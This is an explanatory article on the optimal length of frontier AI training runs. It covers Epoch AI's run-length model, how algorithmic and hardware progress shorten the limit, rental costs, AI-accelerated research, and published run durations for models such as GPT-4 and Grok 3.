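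Sevilla, interviewed by Filan (2024) in episode 37 of the podcast AXRP, gave an example of how much a delay can be worth. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $100,000 in 2019. Five years later he trained an equivalent model for about $700. If both figures are right, hardware and software improvements together cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the longest worthwhile run would be almost exactly one year (1 ÷ ln 2.7). Filan called this fall in cost a reverse interest rate, since money becomes more useful the longer the developer keeps it.

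Sevilla also compared a ten-year training run to the first project to sequence human DNA, which, as he recalled, lost to a rival that started later with better technology. The two projects actually finished their first drafts at about the same time, in 2000. The public project had begun in 1990 and the private one in 1998, so the private project did not fall behind by starting later.

### Adding chips during the run

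The calculation with rising budgets assumes that developers buy all their chips on the first day. If they can add chips during the run, a growing budget no longer gives them a reason to wait.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion now and will receive another $100 million next month. If it starts now, it spends the $1 billion on chips today and the $100 million on chips next month. If it waits, it spends all $1.1 billion on chips next month. The $100 million buys the same chips on the same date in both plans, so the plans differ only in how they use the first $1 billion. If the developer waits, that money buys slightly better chips, but they run for a month less, which is the original trade-off between hardware and time.

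In symbols, let h be the growth rate of hardware and b that of the budget B. The compute by the deadline is

C = H(S) × B(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × B′(u) × (T − u) du, with u running from S to T.

The first term is the work of the initial chips. The integral adds the work of the chips the developer buys later, each batch of which runs from its purchase date u until the deadline. The derivative is

dC/dS = H(S) × B(S) × [(h + b)(T − S) − 1 − b(T − S)].

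The two terms with b cancel, which leaves h(T − S) − 1. The best length is again 1 ÷ h, or 3.6 years. Sevilla and colleagues call this hardware swapping, but the formula adds new chips without replacing the old ones.

Software brings the budget back in. Sevilla and colleagues assume that the developer more or less fixes the algorithms at the start, so chips that arrive later have to run the old recipe. A delay improves the recipe for all of them. The more money is on its way, the more compute benefits from the delay. In May 2026 Epoch AI added this case to the analysis, using a derivation by Sebastian DeLorenzo. With a for the growth rate of software, g for h + b and L for the run length, the best length satisfies

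(1 + a/g) × hL + (ab/g²) × (e^(gL) − 1) = 1.

The equation has no simple solution for L, but a computer can solve it numerically. At the 2022 rates, L is 10.2 months. This is between the 6.5 months for a developer who has to buy everything on the first day and the 1.2 years for one whose budget never grows.

### The 2025 estimate

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, updated the case with hardware and software. They used algorithmic progress of 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 6x, and hardware price-performance growth of 1.35x, with an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. The best length is

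1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years,

or 8.6 months. By drawing repeatedly from the possible values of both rates, they obtained an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The same case gave 14.6 months in 2022, and nearly all of the fall comes from the higher estimate of algorithmic progress. Changing only the hardware rate would have lowered the 2022 result to 14.3 months, whereas changing only the algorithmic rate would have lowered it to 8.7. Uncertainty about hardware also has little effect, since with algorithmic progress at 3x, hardware growth of 1.25x to 1.47x gives 8.1 to 9.1 months. Most of the interval therefore reflects uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers dispute.

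Epoch AI left rising budgets out of the update because developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run in progress. It kept hardware progress because money spent on chips now cannot be spent on better ones later.

The equation added in 2026 shows that leaving out budget growth is not quite right when software also improves. With the 2025 rates for hardware and software and the 2022 rate for budgets (2.8x a year), the best run length is about 6.6 months. If budgets grow only 2x a year, it is still only 7.2 months. Under the model's assumptions, 8.6 months is therefore somewhat long for a company whose spending is rising fast.

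If developers can change the algorithms during a run, the limit moves the other way. Take the most favourable case, in which a developer adopts each improvement immediately and at no cost, and each one makes the rest of the run more efficient. For a fixed budget, the best length becomes

ln(1 + a/h) ÷ a,

which is about 17 months at the 2025 rates. Real developers would do worse than this, because some improvements, such as a new network design, do not fit a half-trained model.

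### What a longer run gains and loses

Training beyond the limit still adds raw compute, and the model will usually keep improving. But the extra time gives no advantage over a run that starts later with the same budget and finishing date.

Suppose one developer buys the example cluster today and trains for 17.2 months, twice the best length. At 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, it performs 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A competitor with the same budget starts 8.6 months later and finishes on the same day. By the time it starts, a dollar buys 1.24 times as much computing power, so it performs 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in half the time. Its algorithms are also 2.2 times as efficient, so its effective compute is 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, measured by the first developer's algorithms. That is 36 percent more than the first developer's total, with about 38 percent fewer operations.

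If only training compute counted, the best length at the 2025 rates would be 1 ÷ ln 1.35, or 3.3 years. Between 8.6 months and 3.3 years, lengthening a run with the same finishing date and budget raises its training compute but lowers its effective compute. A company could therefore set a record for training compute with a run too long to produce the best model for its budget.

### How flat the optimum is

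A developer can miss the best length by a wide margin and lose little. Suppose a run lasts x times the best length. It lasts x ÷ g years, so it has x times as long to compute as the best run. It also starts (x − 1) ÷ g years earlier, when chips and algorithms together were worse by a factor of e^(x−1). As a share of the maximum, its effective compute is therefore

x × e^(1−x).

| Multiple of the best length | Run length if the best is 8.6 months | Share of maximum effective compute |
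|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 months | 53% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 months | 82% |
| 0.75 | 6.4 months | 96% |
| 1 | 8.6 months | 100% |
| 1.5 | 12.9 months | 91% |
| 2 | 17.2 months | 74% |
| 3 | 25.7 months | 41% |

Any run lasting about 5 to 13 months keeps at least 90 percent of the maximum. The example run of 90 days keeps 66 percent. It lasts 0.34 times as long as the run of the best length, but it starts 171 days later, so its chips and algorithms are together 1.93 times as good.

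Extending the run from 90 days to 8.6 months would thus multiply effective compute by 1.5. Training compute that grows 5x a year increases by the same factor in about three months. A developer gains much by extending a run from one month to three, but little by extending it from six to nine, so small practical advantages of a shorter run can outweigh the gain from a longer one.

The flatness also makes the uncertainty about g less important. A developer who plans for an 8.6-month run gets 94 percent of the maximum if the best length is actually 6.1 months, and 90 percent if it is 14.2 months.

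### What if progress comes in jumps?

The model assumes that hardware and algorithms improve a little every day. In practice, Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, and a developer who delays for a month between releases gets the same chips as before. Most training runs are short enough to begin and end within one generation.

Sevilla and colleagues expect that a more realistic model, in which progress comes in steps, would sometimes change the best run length by a few months but leave the main conclusions intact. Epoch AI made much the same argument in 2025 and extended it to sudden breakthroughs in algorithms. Neither analysis includes a calculation with stepwise progress.

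Newer data allow a rough test. Epoch AI divided the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by inflation-adjusted spending on them. It counted each 16-bit operation as two 8-bit operations, so that a switch to shorter number formats would not appear as progress. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

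| Hardware growth per year | Best length, hardware only | Best length, with algorithms at 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06x (2023 to mid-2024) | 17 years | 10.4 months |
| 1.49x (average since 2023) | 2.5 years | 8.0 months |
| 2x (after mid-2024) | 1.4 years | 6.7 months |

Jumps in chip supply make the limit on run length almost meaningless if the model includes only hardware progress, but they move it by only about two months in either direction if software progress is included, as Sevilla and colleagues expected. The effect is small because software makes up 79 percent of the combined growth rate in the 2025 estimate. Uneven progress in algorithms could matter more, but there is no comparable quarterly record of it.

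For a single developer, the decision to wait depends more on when new chips arrive than these averages suggest. At the end of 2024, a dollar spent on GB200s bought 1.9 times as much computing power as one spent on H100s. Waiting for chips 1.9 times as good is worthwhile only if the time left until the deadline is more than 2.1 times the wait. If the new chips are three months away, a developer with eight months left should wait, and one with five months left should start immediately. If no new chips are due before the deadline, better software is the only reason to wait, and the best run length is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or 10.9 months.

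Progress is also hard to predict. Sevilla and colleagues did not model this uncertainty, but they borrow the idea from portfolio theory that investors who are unsure of the future should avoid tying up money in long projects. They conclude that their estimates are probably too high. A simple calculation supports this. If a year's wait is equally likely to make algorithms two or six times as efficient, the average gain is 4x, whereas steady growth at the midpoint of the two exponential growth rates would give only 3.5x. For a developer who wants the most effective compute on average, this uncertainty therefore makes waiting more valuable and the best run shorter.

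### What if there is no deadline?

Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has the same effect as a deadline, even though researchers usually do not have to finish on a particular day and are often willing to wait longer for a better result. Many companies start runs at different times. Among the models released in any one quarter, the one trained with the most compute will tend to come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. The others fall behind, even if nobody planned run lengths with this in mind.

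This argument works best for companies with similar budgets, and the flatness of the optimum weakens it. A company that trains for 90 days can match a rival that trains for 8.6 months if it spends 1.5 times as much. AI developers' spending can easily differ by more than that, so the most compute-intensive model of a quarter may simply come from the richest company.

Gottbrath and colleagues give a better answer, because their version has no deadline. A developer who wants to reach a target for effective compute as soon as possible faces the same limit of 1 ÷ g. At the 2025 rates, if a run would take 24 months starting today, the developer should wait 8.8 months and then train for 8.6, finishing more than six months sooner. If the run would take 12 months, the developer should wait 2.9 months, but this saves only about 16 days. If it would take less than 8.6 months, the developer should start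 right away. The limit is therefore an upper bound on the length of sensible runs, not a prediction that developers will train for that long.

### Buying and renting chips

The model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, but many developers rent computing power by the hour. At a fixed rental price, 100 chips for 90 days cost the same as 1,000 chips for nine days, so a developer can shorten a run without paying more. If prices keep falling and algorithms keep improving, the developer should wait until just before the deadline and then rent a very large number of chips.

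Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to rented hardware when a run needs only a small part of the available capacity, and that renting favours shorter runs. They did not study this case in depth because they were interested in the largest runs, and the companies that usually trained the largest models, such as Google and Meta, owned their chips.

The size of the largest runs supports that choice. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the shortest time in which the example run could finish efficiently is 11 days. That would take more than 800,000 H100s, over half the capacity of the largest known data centre. Few cloud companies could rent out that many connected chips for less than two weeks.

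The problem remains when a company owns its chips, because it can reuse them. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, so the example cluster's 100,000 chips would have cost $2.6 billion before servers, networks and buildings. After a 90-day run, the owner can use the chips to train another AI model or serve customers. A short run therefore costs the owner less than the run-length model implies, which again favours shorter runs. However, an owner that has already paid for a cluster has less reason to wait for better hardware, which favours longer runs. If only software progress matters, the best length is 10.9 months instead of 8.6.

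The case for waiting and then renting also depends on falling prices, but in 2026 prices sometimes rose. The hourly price of renting an H100 rose 22 percent, from $2.69 to $3.28, in the month to 7 September, according to figures from the computing marketplace Ornn cited in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had apparently turned to the older H100.

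At those prices, renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days would have cost $581 million in early August and $708 million a month later. A developer with a fixed budget who waited that month would have got 18 percent fewer chip-hours. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would have made each hour 9.6 percent more useful, so the developer would have ended up with 10 percent less effective compute. Prices swung widely within those 30 days, so the rise may not have lasted, but a developer cannot count on chips getting cheaper during a shortage.

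## How the pace of algorithmic progress changes the limit

The longest worthwhile training run lasts 1 ÷ g years, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of hardware progress are fairly close together, but estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.3x to 60x a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Best length at 1.35x price-performance (months) | Best length at 1.49x (months) |
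|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 21.3 | 18.2 |
| 2x | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| 3x | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 6x | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 10x | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 60x | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If the rate of algorithmic progress is 3x, switching to Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49x shortens the limit by only about two weeks. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 2x to 10x shortens it by more than seven months.

Effective compute changes slowly near the optimal run length, so a wrong estimate of the rate loses less of it than the table might suggest. A developer who trains for 8.6 months gets 79 percent of the maximum effective compute if the true rate is 10x a year, but only 37 percent if it is 60x.

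### How researchers estimate the rate

The 2022 version of the run-length model took its rate of algorithmic progress from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI trained later image classifiers until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and counted the operations each needed. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. It therefore needed 44 times fewer operations in total, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

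The result depends on the exact target. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The result also depends on the task. In machine translation, the compute needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years, which is nearly 4x a year.

The estimate of 3x a year for language models comes from a study by Anson Ho and colleagues that covers only pre-training. The study's original interval was 1.8x to 5.3x. Ho's February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5x to 64x for the same study after an update to the data. With the wider interval, the limit in the run-length model could be anywhere from 2.7 to 17 months.

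Ho acknowledges weaknesses in these estimates. One of his papers assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, and another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. Ho still thinks that severalfold progress each year is likely, because different methods support this. His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x.

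### Gains from scale and from data

If algorithmic efficiency had grown by 3x a year or a little less, it would have risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models one at a time to find which were responsible for this gain. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Others described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

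Much of the rest appears to come from innovations that help more at larger scale. The main one is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. According to Ho's survey, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The other large contribution was the Chinchilla scaling law, which corrected the balance between model size and data.

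Between those two sizes, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as compute^0.42. If this continued at larger sizes, a developer who kept the same Transformer and used 5x more compute every year would see its advantage over an LSTM grow by a factor of 5^0.42, or about 2x, each year. An estimate that compares new models with old ones can count this growth as algorithmic progress, but the growth gives a developer no reason to delay a run, because the Transformer is already available.

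At a fixed scale of 10^23 FLOP, the study's results imply an average gain of 2.23x a year, which would put the limit at 10.9 months. This rate mostly reflects two past changes, so it would continue only if changes of similar size are still to come. The study's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and Ho calls the extrapolation over five more orders of magnitude heroic.

Better data may explain another large part of the measured progress, as Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic data with other models. Unlike gains from scale, better data can be a reason to delay starting a training run, at least if the data has to be ready when training starts.

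### What the headline rates count

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 1.3x a year. He counts better data, longer context windows and new kinds of training separately. At 1.3x a year, the limit would be 21 months if nothing else improved.

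Byrnes also suspects that some higher figures count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Suppose a company with 60 percent utilisation buys more chips, falls to 40 percent because of network problems, and then has its engineers restore utilisation to 60 percent. The engineers may regard this as a 1.5x efficiency improvement. But overall utilisation hasn't changed, and the growth in training compute already includes the gain, so a forecaster who multiplies that growth by the company's efficiency figure counts the gain twice.

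Hardware gains can also be counted twice. When a new chip supports shorter number formats, engineers have to adapt the training method to use them, so the speedup may be counted as algorithmic progress even though hardware price-performance already includes it. If Amodei's 4x included all of the 1.35x from hardware, the correct limit would be 8.7 months, and counting hardware again would shorten it to 7.1 months.

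Byrnes checks his argument against nanochat, a small training program by Karpathy. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost over seven years could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x faster software and 8x better data. On that split, learning algorithms and data together improved 1.7x a year, and the limit is 14.5 months.

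Byrnes says the split is guesswork, and he has no experience of training language models. GPT-2 is also too weak to provide much evidence about newer methods, such as training models to reason at length. But his accounting shows why it is necessary to check what a rate of 3x or 4x includes before putting it into the formula.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can reproduce an existing result with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how fast the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate across levels is 16x a year, and a weighted average gives about 60x.

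The slopes are erratic because there are so few models at each level, and one slope reached 30,000x a year. The overall guess in the same analysis is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

Catching up can be faster than advancing because a developer can learn from a model that already exists. In distillation, a smaller model trains on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's survey gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. A company building the most capable model has no better model to learn from.

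The right rate for the run-length model therefore depends on the developer's aim. For a company that wants to match last year's best model cheaply, 16x to 60x a year may be realistic, and its runs should last no more than about three or four months. For a company competing at the frontier, the relevant rate is how much a later start would improve the recipe for a run of its own size.

Nobody can observe the frontier rate directly, since that would mean training an enormous model with old methods for comparison. The frontier rate is not necessarily lower than the rate of catching up. Hernandez and Brown think that measurements against old targets underestimate progress, because the first system to do something new often relies on ideas that save vast amounts of compute. They suggest that scaling up an early game-playing program to match AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.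 For frontier pre-training, 3x a year remains a reasonable central figure, but the evidence does not rule out 2x or 6x.

### Progress that a developer can add later

A developer gains nothing by delaying a run to wait for an improvement that it can add at the end. Suppose a fraction s of algorithmic progress has to be in place at the start and the developer can apply the rest to the finished model. With growth rates a for algorithms and h for hardware, the best length is

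1 ÷ (h + s × a).

The table uses hardware progress of 1.35x a year. If algorithms improve 10x a year and half of that improvement (on a log scale) has to be in place at the start of a run, for example, only √10 ≈ 3.2x a year counts towards the limit.

| Share needed at the start | Best length at 3x a year (months) | At 6x (months) | At 10x (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 10.7 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
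| 50% | 14.1 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 20.9 | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| 0% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Researchers have not measured this share. The data are easier to change than the network design, because a developer can adjust the mixture of texts during a run. One reader of Sevilla and colleagues' analysis pointed out that developers can also resume from a checkpoint with an improved learning method.

An improvement that arrives midway through a run is worth less than one that applies to the finished model, because it doesn't benefit the operations already performed, so developers still have some reason to wait. Even if they could adopt every improvement immediately during a run, the limit would fall from 17 months with algorithmic progress of 3x a year to 11 months at 10x a year.

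Other improvements need only a short extra stage of training. Byrnes describes YaRN, a method that prepares a model trained mostly on short texts to handle long ones. Reasoning training also builds on an existing pre-trained model. Ho's survey puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5, scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

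A rate of 10x a year that includes post-training may therefore be compatible with a limit of 8.6 months, because only the pre-training progress has to be ready when the main run starts. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3x a year, though it gave no reasoning. Multiplying this by 3x for pre-training gives 9x, close to Ho's best guess of 10x. The 3x estimate by Ho and colleagues never included post-training, so there is no post-training progress to subtract from it.

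A reused base model falls behind as pre-training methods improve, so at some point training a new one is a better use of resources than more post-training on the old one.

### Faster progress from AI-assisted research

These estimates all rely on past data, and progress may have accelerated since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

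The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

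The score measures capability, not compute efficiency, so "twice as fast" does not mean that algorithmic progress went from 3x to 6x a year. Doubling a growth rate squares the yearly factor, which would turn 3x into 9x and reduce the limit to 4.8 months. The effect could be larger still. Suppose the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that training compute grew 5x a year and algorithms improved 3x before the acceleration. If the score now rises k times as fast while training compute still grows 5x, the new growth rate of algorithms is

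k × (ln 5 + ln 3) − ln 5.

If k = 1.1, algorithmic progress would be 3.9x a year and the limit would be 7.2 months. The limit would fall to 4.8 months if k = 1.4 (8.9x a year) and to 3.1 months if k = 1.9 (34x a year). These figures are very uncertain, because they combine industry-wide averages with one company's scores and assume that the acceleration affects pre-training.

That last assumption may well be wrong. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, so its acceleration could be the same change arriving late. If so, the acceleration came largely from post-training and barely affects how long pre-training should last. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so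 outsiders cannot easily tell which stage of training improved.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 percent, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles.

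For a given rate of algorithmic progress, the best run length is the same whatever causes the progress. But the cause affects whether that rate can last, since a company that needs ever more chips for experiments has fewer left for its final training runs.

If AI eventually automates the research completely, training time could slow progress. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson estimates, very roughly, that software efficiency would have to double five times for the pace of research to double. For the whole cycle of research and training to become twice as fast, training time also has to halve. The developer can halve it with a sixth doubling, by training an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a better one with the same compute. Needing six doublings instead of five makes acceleration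 take about 20 percent longer. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

Retraining matters more if automation arrives suddenly, before runs have become shorter. Davidson modelled a company that has just spent 100 days training a system able to do all AI research, with algorithms becoming twice as efficient every month. In one version, capabilities approach infinity (where the model stops being realistic) after 8 months without retraining and 27 months with it. If the initial run takes 30 days instead of 100, the time with retraining falls from 27 months to 16.

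At that pace, the run-length formula gives a limit of only 42 days. A 100-day run would get 61 percent of the maximum effective compute and a 30-day run would get 95 percent, so a company that expected the acceleration would already have shortened its runs.

How much algorithmic progress could shorten training runs depends on how well training can be spread across chips, as Davidson acknowledges. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the most compute a given type of chip can deliver efficiently is proportional to the square of the run length. A run already at that limit would have to use a quarter of the compute, not half, to finish in half the time. Halving the run length would therefore take two doublings of algorithmic efficiency instead of one, and the pace of the whole cycle would double after seven doublings instead of six.

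## How long runs last and why developers stop them

The largest training runs of known length each took about three months, well short of the 8.6-month limit in the run-length model. Even so, Epoch AI finds that run length has grown 1.2x a year since 2010 among notable models in all fields, excluding fine-tuned models. It estimates faster growth among frontier language models, at 1.4x a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 1.3x to 1.5x), so their run length doubles about every two years. This estimate comes from 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out.

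Run length may have grown more slowly in recent years than the average since 2020 suggests. Epoch AI lists the lengths of six runs that used more than 10^25 FLOP, and all six lasted between 89 and 104 days.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
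| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in a slightly shorter run. If run length had grown 1.4x a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. Run length increased mostly before then, from 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 to 64 days for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 95 days for GPT-4. Six runs are too few to show that the trend has stopped, and some of the lengths are estimates.

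Much longer runs are possible. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days, and DreamerV3, a research program for games, trained for 272. Falcon-180B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, trained for 180 days, twice as long as Grok 3, but used only about 1 percent as much compute.

The leading developers do not disclose how long they trained their current models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the main runs behind the best models of 2026 lasted two months or eight. Epoch AI's list has no Anthropic model, no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Google language model after Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces the GPT-4 figure to leaked data, which suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days.

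### What the published durations cover

Smaller developers publish more, but their figures cover different stages of training. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* reports that Meituan, a Chinese technology company, pre-trained LongCat-Flash (2025) on 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, and that the cluster was available 98.48 percent of the time. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reports 33 days of pre-training for Arcee AI's Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters.

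*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a total of about 56 days for its 32-billion-parameter model, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, including crashes and restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists each stage of a smaller project separately.

| Model | Chips | Length | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | Tens of thousands, type not given | Within 30 days | Pre-training |
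| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 512, then 1,024 H100s | 56 days | Pre-training, mid-training and long-context training (47 days), then post-training (9 days) |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s | 33 days | Pre-training |
| EngGPT2 | Up to 512 A100s | 23 days | Pre-training, without 7 days of mid-training and 20 hours of long-context training |
| Beam | 6,144 B300s | 21.9 days | Pre-training, including 1.7 days of other use |

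Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller set of better or more specialised data, and long-context training teaches the model to handle longer texts. These stages can take up much of a project's time but little of its compute. EngGPT2's mid-training lasted a week but used only 64 GPUs, so it accounted for about 5 percent of the project's 250,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying the project's total length by its largest number of chips would therefore overestimate its training compute.

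All of these runs are much smaller than the largest ones. Beam's pre-training used about 1 percent as much compute as Grok 3. Small developers often train for about a month, but this difference in scale makes that weak evidence of how long frontier runs last.

### The 2023 test of the run-length model

The run-length model assumes that developers choose a starting date to get the most compute for their money. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023) tested this against real runs. Its author was a student in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI, the institute that published the model.

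The student combined several Epoch AI datasets into a list of 746 training runs. Only 95 had the necessary information, mainly because most lacked a run length. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, which accounted for better hardware, better software and rising budgets and came to 5.4 months. The other versions ranged from 9.1 to 42.6 months.

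On Epoch AI's newer list, OpenAI Five's run lasted 9.7 months, which also exceeds the 9.1-month version of the limit. Developers can train for longer than the limit, but the model implies that starting later would produce a better result for the same money.

The student then checked whether developers behaved as the model assumes, and found little sign of it.

- **Chip age.** The average run used a GPU design that was 2.54 years old. By the student's estimate, such a chip gave about half as much computing power per dollar as the best one available. Restricting the data to runs above 10^20 FLOP raised the average age to three years.
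- **Length against chip quality.** If developers gave up training time to wait for better chips, longer runs in any given year should have used worse chips. The only year with such a pattern was 2016, for which there were four data points.
- **Compute per dollar.** Longer runs kept gaining compute per dollar. Among runs of more than 100 hours, run length accounted for 85 percent of the variation (R² = 0.85), so developers could apparently have got more for their money by training for longer.

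The student also emailed many AI researchers, but many did not reply, and many of those who did could not reveal how they planned runs. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict for anyone to plan runs around it. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware midway.

The student was therefore more than 95 percent confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85 percent confident that it would remain inaccurate. The student proposed a cruder limit of about six months for runs before 2030, because the longest run in the data had lasted that long and extrapolating from each year's longest run gave about 6.6 months for 2030.

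Jaime Sevilla, the lead author of the run-length model, replied in a comment that he still thought the argument gave a compelling upper bound. He expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. But he agreed that developers were mostly weighing the improvement they saw during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

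The two positions are largely compatible, because the student tested how developers make decisions and Sevilla was defending a limit on the outcome. The data on compute per dollar illustrate the difference. The student calculated each run's cost from the full price of its chips and assumed 30 percent utilisation for every run, so compute per dollar was the chip's price-performance multiplied by the run length and a constant. Run lengths varied by several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation between run length and compute per dollar was almost inevitable.

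The model predicts the same correlation for short runs. If only hardware improves, compute per dollar peaks at a run length of 42.6 months, and a six-month run gets about five times as much compute per dollar as a one-month run. The correlation therefore confirms that developers stopped long before the peak. This contradicts the model as a description of their behaviour, but not as an upper bound on run length.

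These data give the bound little positive support, though, because many other explanations would also produce runs of six months or less. Sevilla and colleagues' argument from competition adds little because the optimum is so flat.

### Old chips and the decision to wait

Later data on chip age support the student's finding. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use for frontier models, from its release to the publication of the last model among the ten largest that used it. The median was 3.9 years for five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, and 2.6 years for seven older designs. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, so developers were still training some of the largest models on chips that had at least one successor.

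These figures give the age of a design at its last use, not its typical age. They are slightly too high because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it. Epoch AI also could not identify the chips for 24 of 88 frontier models, though it judged that only nine of these could affect the result.

Using old chips isn't necessarily a mistake. The student's model counts the full purchase price of the chips as a cost of each run, but a developer that already owns its chips would be waiting only for better algorithms, which puts the limit on run length at 10.9 months. The evidence on chip age therefore undermines the part of the model that has the least effect on its result.

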